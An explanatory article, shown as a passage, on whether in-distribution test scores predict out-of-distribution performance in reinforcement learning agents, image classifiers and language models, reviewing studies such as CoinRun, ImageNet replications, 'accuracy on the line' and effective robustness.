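# Does in-distribution generalization predict out-of-distribution performance in reinforcement learning and supervised learning?

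## What it means for one test score to predict another

Generalization is how well a machine learning model performs on data outside the sample it learned from. Researchers usually measure it by setting some of the data aside before training and scoring the model on them afterwards. Those test examples are new to the model but come from the same distribution as the training data, so the score measures in-distribution (ID) generalization. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is how well the model performs on data from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in some identifiable way, such as scans from another hospital's machine, a game with faster enemies, or a physical robot in place of a simulated one. This difference is called a distribution shift. People who deploy a model mostly care about its OOD score but usually have only its ID score, so it matters whether the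 ID score is a usable predictor of the OOD score. The question comes up in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, and in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, collects reward and adjusts its behavior to collect more.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of agent on 500 levels of CoinRun, a small platform game that OpenAI built for research. One kind processed the screen image with a three-layer neural network, Nature-CNN, and the other with a deeper one, IMPALA-CNN. They performed almost equally well on the training levels, where Nature-CNN solved 97.9% and IMPALA-CNN 99.2%. On levels that neither had seen before, Nature-CNN solved 70.5% and IMPALA-CNN 80.3%. A developer who needs an agent for new levels of the same kind would therefore be right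 to choose IMPALA-CNN. But it is unclear whether the ten-point lead would hold on levels of a different kind, such as ones with darker graphics or with pits wider than any in training.

### Two inferences from one score

The developer in this story makes two inferences, and they need different support. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call the first a generalization inference, which goes from the score on a finite test set to the expected score on the distribution it was drawn from. They give three sufficient conditions for it: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The CoinRun experiment comfortably meets all three. The test levels were not used in training, the same generator built them, and each reported figure averages 10,000 episodes per agent. For an agent that solves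 80% of levels, the standard error over 10,000 independent episodes is about 0.4 percentage points, far smaller than a ten-point lead.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step to darker levels or wider pits an extrapolation inference. It needs the further premise that performance holds up across the related problems and distributions in question. Testing on more levels of the old kind reduces the sampling error of the ID score but cannot establish that premise.

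The generalization gap, which often appears beside the two test scores, is performance on the training data minus performance on a test set, and it mainly measures overfitting. For IMPALA-CNN agents in CoinRun, the gap was 32.8 points with 100 training levels, 18.9 with 500, 1.8 with 4,000 and 0.3 with 16,000. An agent trained on few levels can largely memorize them. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which announced the game, gives an average episode length of about 100 timesteps. Training ran for 256 million timesteps, so an agent with 500 levels played each of them roughly 5,000 times. One architecture's lead over the other also depended on the number of training levels. With 100, both scored about 67% on unseen levels.

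### Levels as contexts

Classifying a set of game levels as ID or OOD requires some formal definitions from reinforcement learning. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each timestep the environment is in a state *s* and the agent takes an action *a*. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the total reward of an episode, and the goal of training is to find a policy with high expected return.

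In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Between them are chasms, saws and enemies that move back and forth, and a single collision is fatal. The episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 timesteps. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin, and the reward is always the same size, so its average return is proportional to the share of levels it finishes.

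One Markov decision process describes one level, which is no use for talking about new levels. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build on the contextual Markov decision process. It adds a context *c* to the state. Each episode begins with a draw of *c* from a context distribution *p*(*c*), and *c* then stays fixed until the episode ends. The context may affect where the agent starts, how the world responds, what earns reward and what the agent can observe. Fix *c* and an ordinary decision process *M*<sub>c</sub> remains. The expected return of a policy over the whole collection *M* is an average over contexts:

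R(π, *M*) = E<sub>c∼p(c)</sub> [ R(π, *M*<sub>c</sub>) ]

The idea stretches well beyond games. Kirk and colleagues offer the example of medical treatment, where the patient is the context, and of driving, where the context includes the city, the weather and the destination. In CoinRun the context is the level seed, the number from which the generator builds a level. The same level seed always gives the same level. (The training seed is a different thing: it fixes the randomness of one training run.)

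If we draw 500 training seeds and a separate set of test seeds at random from all the level seeds the generator accepts, both sets come from the same *p*(*c*). The average return on the test seeds therefore estimates R(π, *M*), the expected return on the generator's distribution, just as accuracy on held-out photographs estimates accuracy on the population of photographs behind a dataset. The held-out levels have new layouts, but they are in-distribution because the same process generates them.

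The test seeds count as in-distribution even though training used a distribution concentrated on 500 seeds and the test used one spread over billions, which is how Kirk and colleagues describe the context distributions. Every finite training set differs from its population in this sense, and nobody calls a held-out photograph out-of-distribution for that reason. If this difference were enough, no test would count as in-distribution.

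Papers use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), on racing with unseen vehicles, applies it to a subset of contexts held out from training. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses it when the training and test context distributions have different supports, meaning that they give positive probability to different sets of contexts. These definitions work when a context is a vehicle or a physical parameter, but applied to a bare list of level seeds, they would turn any random split into a distribution shift. It is safer to ask whether anyone can describe how the test contexts differ from the training contexts. "Seeds above 199" doesn't describe any feature of a level, since the seed only starts a random number generator. Moving the coin away from the far right is a difference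 we can describe, and no seed in the original game produces such a level. The later discussion of what unseen levels cannot reveal covers the effect of this change.

### The Procgen protocol

CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, a suite used in much of this research. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) set out its protocol in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game for 200 million timesteps. In the easy setting, meant for researchers with less computing power, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million timesteps. Both settings test the agent on the full distribution of levels, with no further learning. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the protocol, training on level seeds 0 to 199 and testing on seeds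 from 200 upward.

Because the games have different reward scales, Cobbe and colleagues combine their scores using a normalized return, (*R* − *R*<sub>min</sub>) / (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>). For most games *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest achievable return. *R*<sub>min</sub> is the return of a policy trained with the screen masked. In CoinRun *R*<sub>max</sub> is 10 and *R*<sub>min</sub> is 5, so a raw return of 8 becomes a normalized return of 0.6. Raw scores can be misleading, since an agent that can't see the screen can still get half the maximum return in CoinRun.

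Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, and Kirk and colleagues both point out a weakness of the generalization gap: an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly on training and test levels. In eight of the games, Keshari measured the return of a random policy on the same levels as the trained agents. In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem, agents trained for 25 million timesteps averaged 6.94 on training levels, far above the random policy's 3.54. On held-out levels they averaged 3.00, and the random policy averaged 3.15. The gap is large, but the held-out score is indistinguishable from chance, so this ID score gives no basis for predicting an OOD score.

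Keshari also found that an agent's score can depend heavily on how it selects actions from its policy. In Miner, a digging game, agents that sampled actions from their policy's probabilities scored 5.93 on held-out levels. The same trained networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, below the random policy's 1.17. If a study measures ID performance with one rule and OOD performance with the other, the difference between the scores may have little to do with the distribution shift.

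Kirk and colleagues still see a supporting role for the generalization gap. Given two algorithms, a user might prefer the one with the smaller gap, even if its test score is lower, in the hope that its performance will change less in a new setting. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the gap in a standard Procgen experiment compares performance on training levels with performance on ID test levels. The argument assumes that an algorithm with similar scores on those two sets will also be stable under a distribution shift, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

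### What a generator lets a researcher hold out

Procgen has a more basic limit, and Kirk and colleagues build their classification of evaluation protocols around it. They surveyed 55 environments and asked what each lets a researcher control. In a purely procedural environment, researchers can control only the seed. They can train on one level, on a small set of levels (the Procgen choice) or on everything except a few held-out seeds, and the only meaningful test is on the full distribution or a sample from it. The protocol can therefore vary only how many contexts the agent sees. Such an experiment can show that an agent needs 10,000 levels rather than 500, but not whether it copes with stronger gravity, because the generator has no setting for gravity.

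In controllable environments, experimenters can set the factors of variation directly. The survey's example has two factors, friction and gravity. Suppose training covers friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. Testing within those ranges and combinations is interpolation. Testing at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9 is combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has trained on each value but never on the two together. (Kirk and colleagues also describe this region as the convex hull of the training contexts, but the hull is narrower and excludes their own example.) Testing at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values are outside the training ranges.

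Interpolation in this sense is an ID test as long as the test values are as frequent as they were in training. Combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation are OOD tests, and the experimenter can say exactly what changed and by how much. Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to rise roughly from interpolation along an ordered factor, such as friction, to extrapolation along an unordered one, such as a type of object the agent has never encountered. They see no reason to expect standard methods to behave correctly when a test involves any extrapolation, and think the agent will need prior knowledge or adaptation during the test.

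They recommend combining the two designs, using a generator for variety and controls for the factors under study. Some tools already offer such controls. *C-Procgen* (2023) adds adjustable parameters to all 16 Procgen games, covering game mechanics, the agent's attributes and the complexity of the map. CARL, the benchmark in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026), also lets users set the features of the environment directly. Without such additions, a Procgen result includes no OOD score, even if the agent was tested on many unseen levels.

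### Level, order and gain

When an experimenter has both scores for several agents, "the ID score predicts the OOD score" can mean different things. The ID score may predict the level of the OOD score, so that an agent that solves 80% of held-out levels will solve about 80% of the shifted ones, or some other percentage that can be calculated in advance. Someone deciding whether an agent is safe to release needs this kind of prediction. The ID score may also predict the order of the agents, so that the better agent on held-out levels is also the better one after the shift. This is enough for model selection, the choice among trained models or methods by a score. Or the gain from a new training method on held-out levels, say six points, may predict the size of its gain under the shift. A researcher needs this to decide whether the method is worth the extra resources it requires.

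The invented scores below show how these can differ. Four agents take an ID test and then three OOD tests, each with a different distribution shift. Each score is the percentage of levels solved.

| Agent | Held-out levels (ID) | Dark backgrounds | Longer levels | Faster enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 41 | 79 | 50 |
| B | 78 | 42 | 80 | 51 |
| C | 80 | 43 | 77 | 52 |
| D | 82 | 44 | 78 | 70 |
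| R² with ID score | | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Rank correlation with ID score | | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

On dark backgrounds, every agent scores at least 35 points below its ID score, so the ID score is a bad predictor of the OOD score itself. The ranking stays the same, though, and each gain is exactly half as large. On longer levels, the ID score is within four points of each agent's OOD score, but it predicts the ranking and the gains poorly. The two agents with the lowest ID scores now score highest, and replacing A with D, which gains six points on held-out levels, loses one point. With faster enemies, the ranking again matches the ID ranking, but replacing A with D gains 20 points, nearly all of them from the step between C and D.

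The bottom rows hold the two statistics that studies of this question report most often. R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the best-fitting straight line from ID score to OOD score accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the line's summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the OOD scores from their mean. With one predictor, this is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. Dark backgrounds have an R² of 1.00 because every point lies on the line "half the ID score plus three". However, only someone who has already tested a few agents in the dark would know that line and be able to use it for prediction. Because R² is a square, it also doesn't show whether the line slopes up or down. On longer levels the line slopes down, and R² is 0.36.

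Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. Spearman's version ranks the agents on each test, takes the difference *d* between each agent's two ranks, and computes 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) for *n* agents, assuming no ties. A value of 1 means the order is the same on both tests, and −1 means it is completely reversed. On longer levels each of the four agents moves two places, so Σ*d*² is 16 and the result is 1 − 96/60, or −0.6. With faster enemies the rank correlation is 1 but R² is only 0.68, because D's jump makes the scores fit a straight line less well without changing their order.

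Freiesleben and Zezulka report that image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on a fresh version of ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, than on the original test set, but kept their ranking. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the source of that result, includes a comparison in which none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place. The gaps between models are less stable than their ranking, and they shrank when other researchers rescored ImageNet models with labels that allow several correct answers per image. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports inferences about rankings far better than about absolute error rates. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, similarly calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, but adds that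 the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to benchmarks that pool many tasks for language models.

Part of that evidence comes from models that were retrained on the new data. In a study that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, six learning algorithms showed similar gains on ImageNet and on ImageNot, a dataset built to be unlike ImageNet, but the researchers had trained the models from scratch on ImageNot. The result shows that good learning algorithms stay good when used to train models on other data. The developer with the CoinRun agents needs to know whether a model trained on one distribution keeps its rank when it is tested on another, which this study does not show.

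Both statistics also depend on which models are compared. If the table included a fifth, barely trained agent that solved 20% of held-out levels and 22% of the longer ones, R² for longer levels would rise from 0.36 to 0.99 and the rank correlation from −0.6 to 0.2. This wouldn't help anyone choose among A, B, C and D, because the agent with the best ID score would still be third of the four on longer levels. Chance differences between training runs can affect the ranking too. The invented agents are two points apart, while in the CoinRun experiments the test scores of IMPALA-CNN agents with 1,000 training levels had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across five runs, so a ranking based on one run per method would partly reflect luck. The range of models matters for the best-known regularity in the field, the near-straight line that image classifiers form when researchers plot OOD against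 ID accuracy. The line spans very weak to very strong models, and how much it helps someone choose between two strong ones depends on how widely the points scatter at the top.

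## The linear trend found in image classifiers

### Two rebuilt test sets

The linear trend first appeared in a study of overfitting to test sets. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same test images in two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes), so some of the reported progress might have been specific to those images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at UC Berkeley made new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and 10,000 new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded around the same years as the originals.

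Recht and colleagues divide the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the amount by which tuning on the old test set inflated the old score. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. The rest is sampling error in the new test set, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images and so cannot account for ImageNet drops of 11 to 14 points. Separating the other two parts requires scores from many models. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the most recent models should have lost the most, because they followed the most attempts on the same images.

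In fact they lost less than the older ones. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the era of deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Straight lines summarize the results well (accuracies in percent):

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Because both slopes are above 1, each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponds to more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the distribution gap caused most of the drop, though they concede that their method would not detect overfitting that adds the same amount to every model's drop.

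The models' order stayed nearly the same overall but changed more among the top few. On ImageNet, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first. They scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones. Differences this small are within the sampling error.

The size of the drop depended on how people had chosen the images. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked at candidate photographs and picked those that showed a named class. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its selection frequency. The main new test set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original's 0.71, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower on average. On another new set, made only of the photographs that workers picked most often (0.93 on average), accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. This 14-point difference is as wide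 as the range of accuracies among all but the weakest neural networks in the study, yet the scores followed a straight line on both sets. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later pointed out that nobody can measure an image's selection frequency exactly, and that matching new images to old ones on noisy estimates biases the choice. This criticism concerns how far accuracy fell and doesn't undo the finding that the models kept their order.

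### Three thousand models

Rebuilt test sets differ only slightly from the originals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends by running the same experiment on many pairs of distributions. For each pair, they trained models on one distribution, varying the architecture, optimizer, training seed and amount of data. They tested every model on held-out data from that distribution and on data from the other one, then plotted each model's ID and OOD accuracy as a point. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations, including evaluations of partly trained models.

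Before fitting a line, they put both accuracies through the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts an accuracy into the point on the normal curve that has that share of the probability below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The fitted line, with slope *a* and intercept *b*, is

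Φ⁻¹(acc<sub>OOD</sub>) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(acc<sub>ID</sub>) + *b*

Raw accuracies can't follow a sloping line everywhere, because they stop at 0% and 100%. On the raw CIFAR-10 line above, a model that scores 43% on the old test set would score zero on the new one, although random guessing among ten classes gets 10%. For the seven CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues list in their main text, the raw drops range from 2.9 to 12.5 points, but on the probit scale all seven drop by between 0.42 and 0.47. The steep slope of 1.69 is therefore mostly a result of percentages being compressed near 100, and on the probit scale the best of these models is no more robust than the worst.

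On the probit scale, Miller and colleagues found close linear fits for several quite different shifts:

| Training and ID test data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt set of 2019 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS: satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
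| iWildCam-WILDS: wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | Photos from cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result matters most for anyone deploying a model, because models in ordinary use receive data from later dates and different regions. In the last row, the line accounts for only about half of the variation, so the performance of a wildlife model trained from scratch can differ greatly from what the line predicts. Miller and colleagues also found shifts with a weak trend or none, including tissue slides from a new hospital and images with added Gaussian noise. They propose a simple Gaussian model to explain why some shifts produce a line.

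### What moves a model along the line

Most of what a developer adjusts during training only moves a model along the line. In the CIFAR-10.2 experiments, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularization and optimizer settings. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training set. In each case R² stayed at 0.99. Nearest-neighbor classifiers, kernel machines and other older methods also fell on the same line, although they work differently from deep networks. A large network stopped early and a small network trained to the end will therefore have about the same OOD accuracy if they have the same ID accuracy.

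For shifts like these, the ID score predicts how models rank on OOD data unless two of them are very close. Predicting a model's OOD accuracy, or how much it rises with ID accuracy, also requires fitting the line, which ordinarily takes labeled OOD data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need those labels. It uses agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same label, whether right or wrong. When the ID and OOD accuracies of neural networks follow a line, the ID and OOD agreement rates of pairs of those networks follow a line with the same slope and intercept. A developer can fit the agreement line using unlabeled images from the place of deployment, then use it to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

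### What can move a model off the line

Pretraining, a first round of training on another, usually larger dataset, sometimes puts a model on a different line. It also makes "in-distribution" (ID) ambiguous, because the model has learned from two distributions. Miller and colleagues use "ID" only for the task's own dataset.

Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, continuing their training on each task's own data. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the pretrained models scored higher on both tests but stayed on the same line as the models trained from scratch. On the wildlife photos, they formed a separate line, and the relation between ID and OOD accuracy changed even with the weight decay used in fine-tuning, a setting that pulls a network's weights toward zero. Miller and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that networks learn to cope with many viewpoints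 from ImageNet. This would help with photos from a wildlife camera at a new angle but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

Zero-shot use, in which a model performs a task without training on the task's data, had a clearer effect. ImageNet includes the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 images by restricting the possible answers to those ten. The results formed another line, closer to the diagonal on which both accuracies are equal but still below it. These models had never trained on CIFAR-10, so nothing in their training favored the old test images over the new ones. The remaining drop suggests that the new images are harder for current methods, although humans do about equally well on both sets. The larger drop of ordinary CIFAR-10 models would then be partly due to their specialization in the original data.

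### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy, then a high OOD score alone does not show that a training method protects against a shift. The method may only have produced a better model in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a quantity that they call effective robustness. For a model *f* it is

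ρ(*f*) = acc<sub>OOD</sub>(*f*) − β(acc<sub>ID</sub>(*f*))

where β is the OOD accuracy that the fitted line predicts from the model's ID accuracy. They fitted the line to 78 standard ImageNet models, which nobody had trained with robustness in mind. They used the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which rescales an accuracy *p* in much the same way as the probit.

Suppose the standard models lie on a probit line with slope 0.7 and intercept 0. An ID accuracy of 0.90 has a probit value of 1.282. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, and Φ(0.897) is about 0.815, the predicted OOD accuracy. For an ID accuracy of 0.95, the prediction is about 0.875. A model with an ID accuracy of 0.90 and an OOD accuracy of 0.85 therefore has an effective robustness of about 3.5 points. A standard model would need an ID accuracy of about 0.93 to do as well under the shift. On this line, raising ID accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95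 raises predicted OOD accuracy by 6.0 points, but raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 adds only 3.6. Even with a perfect fit, the OOD gain from a given ID gain depends on the starting accuracy.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of a model trained with some protective method minus the OOD accuracy of the same model without it. One test scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst in short stretches of video. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But for those with the common ResNet-50 design, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points. The training lowered ordinary accuracy so much that accuracy under the shift fell too. OOD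 accuracy is the better basis for choosing a model to deploy, while effective robustness helps explain where that accuracy comes from.

Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, most techniques designed for robustness gave no effective robustness to naturally arising shifts, such as photographs collected in a different way. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several of these shifts, and the gains were modest. The best models trained this way had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points. More data alone did not guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had effective robustness of −0.23 points.

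### Which test set is in-distribution?

The baseline β depends on the choice of ID test set, and there is no obvious choice when models have different training data. This became a pressing problem with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images paired with captions, and with similar later models. Researchers reported unusually high effective robustness for these models, but they used ImageNet as the ID test set even though the models had not trained on it.

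In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared 36 ImageNet models with 13 models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. They used ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test for both groups. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models generally lay above the ImageNet models and so appeared more robust. When they plotted the same OOD scores against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, most of the ImageNet line lay above the YFCC line. Each group appeared more robust when the other group's in-distribution test set was used, because its low accuracy on that test set led to a low prediction of its OOD accuracy.

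Their repair is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID test sets at once:

logit(β) = *w*<sub>1</sub> · logit(acc<sub>1</sub>) + *w*<sub>2</sub> · logit(acc<sub>2</sub>) + *b*

Predicting OOD accuracy from accuracy on two ID test sets, one for each training dataset, gives a plane instead of a line. The plane was fitted to models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. It improved on the line most when ImageNet models were compared with models trained on LAION, a web-scale collection of captioned images. For the OOD test set ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 with one ID test set to 0.982 with two. Averaged over four OOD test sets, the LAION models' effective robustness, meaning their OOD accuracy above what the fit predicts, fell from 5.96 points to zero.

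Some of this improvement is automatic, because the fit included those LAION models and adding a predictor never worsens a regression's fit to its own data. Stronger evidence comes from models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and left out of the fit. For the CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R alone, predictions from ImageNet accuracy were almost 40 points too low, and the plane reduced the error to 7.5 points.

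The correction requires an ID test set for every training distribution involved, so it does not work for models whose training data is private. It also assumes that the two ID test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the OOD test. It raises doubt about the gains that Taori and colleagues attributed to more varied data, because they too measured ID accuracy only on ImageNet.

### Newer vision models

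These studies date from 2019 to 2023, and most of their models were trained on a single labeled dataset. Many vision models now train on huge web datasets, which makes it hard to say what is OOD for them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that blur and compression artifacts are already common in web images. Most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, an older robustness test, are therefore no longer OOD for models trained on such images, and high scores on it may reflect exposure to these corruptions more than generalization. Li and colleagues designed six new distortions to be OOD even for web-scale datasets. These seriously challenged the models of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o, though the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

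The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy has persisted in newer classifiers. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test that changes images gradually, larger models had higher OOD accuracy. But in one family of models, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36 after controlling for ID accuracy, so size added no robustness beyond what ID accuracy predicted. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies a similar control to language models. It tests whether models that do well on one OOD test also do well on another, after subtracting the part of each score that ID performance explains. Without this step, two OOD tests could appear to measure a common robustness merely because better models score higher on both.

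### From accuracy to loss in language models

For language models, researchers usually look for a trend in losses instead of accuracies. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of this loss. The loss on held-out text from the training corpus is an ID score, and downstream tasks, such as science questions or commonsense puzzles, serve as the OOD test.

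Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, set out to find which choices change the relation between the two. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different stages of training. For each configuration they fitted a curve called a shifted power law:

*L*<sub>test</sub> ≈ *K* · (*L*<sub>val</sub> − *E*<sub>val</sub>)<sup>κ</sup> + *E*<sub>test</sub>

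Here *L*<sub>val</sub> is the loss on general text and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the loss on the correct answers of a downstream task. The two *E* terms are the lowest losses a model trained on the given data can reach, and *K* and κ are fitted parameters. When κ = 1, the curve is a straight line. They then changed one factor at a time, such as the tokenizer or the architecture, and checked whether the new models fell on the original curve.

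Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way. The tokenizer and the architecture usually made little difference, and model size, context length and the optimizer settings tested made almost none. The results for Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model with a quite different architecture, show the contrast between the effects of data and architecture. Each model had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens from either C4, a collection of general web text, or FineWeb-Edu, web text filtered for educational value. The validation loss is an average over five text collections, so it is only partly an in-distribution score.

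| Model | Pretraining data | Average validation loss | Average downstream loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same validation loss, but their downstream losses differ by 0.74. Models with different architectures trained on the same data differ by at most 0.16 in downstream loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose data for downstream performance and can choose the architecture for efficiency. Some care is needed when two models are close, however, because with both datasets Mamba has a higher validation loss than Llama but a lower downstream loss. Choosing by validation loss would therefore pick the model that performs worse downstream in each pair.

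Loss can also be predictable when accuracy is not. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, followed the power law even though its accuracy never rose above chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss in only 18 of them (39%). In the others, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. The results also depended on the choice of validation data, a problem similar to one Shi and colleagues had found with images. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on a corpus called RedPajama seemed better than models trained on C4 when judged by their validation loss on C4, but worse when judged by their loss on computer code. Some of the irregularity came from the selection of models. On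 the task BoolQ, one group of models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, while a group with a wider range showed one.

### Same data, same loss, different results

Work from 2026 qualifies the finding that training settings hardly matter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had tested only a few settings, namely learning rates, schedules, weight decay and two closely related optimizers. Runs with one of these optimizers, Adam, mostly failed to converge, and the researchers left those runs out. *Nexus* (2026) introduces a change to the optimizer that improves downstream performance while leaving the pretraining loss nearly the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in the weight decay used in pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to perform better downstream, but three of the five groups of models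 included cases where the model with the lower loss did worse. The weight decay that minimized the loss was not always the best for downstream performance.

The ranking of methods can also change. *OptiSelect* (2026), which studies how the optimizer affects the selection of training data, compares several optimizers on nine tasks that it divides into in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD). AdEMAMix had the best average accuracy on the ID tasks and AdamW on the OOD tasks. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares methods that save memory in pretraining by restricting the form of a network's weights. Across 90 checkpoints, predictions from perplexity correlated with downstream performance at about 0.87. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every model size, but at two of the sizes CoLA beat it on several categories of tasks, even though CoLA was not among the top two on perplexity.

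These exceptions matter because researchers now rely on the regularity. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, assume that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay fixed, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. They use this assumption to draw conclusions about large models from experiments on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. Their method searches hundreds of training configurations for the lowest loss, and the weight-decay result casts doubt on this kind of selection. They limit the method to research that improves the model while holding the data fixed.

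People who compare finished language models from different companies cannot hold the training data fixed. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that language models rank differently on two math tests, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings became much more consistent after every model received a short round of reinforcement learning on the test questions without the correct answers. This suggests that unequal familiarity with the tests had caused much of the disagreement. But the more consistent rankings apply to the models as changed by this training, and someone who plans to use a model without it still has two rankings that disagree.

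## Why models fall on a line, and what the line requires

### What distance bounds allow

Theory about distribution shift is older than the linear trend. Most of it limits the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two distributions:

|acc<sub>ID</sub>(*f*) − acc<sub>OOD</sub>(*f*)| ≤ *d*(*D*<sub>ID</sub>, *D*<sub>OOD</sub>)

One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The proof then takes one step, because "the model labels the example correctly" is an event, so its probability can't differ between the distributions by more than the total variation.

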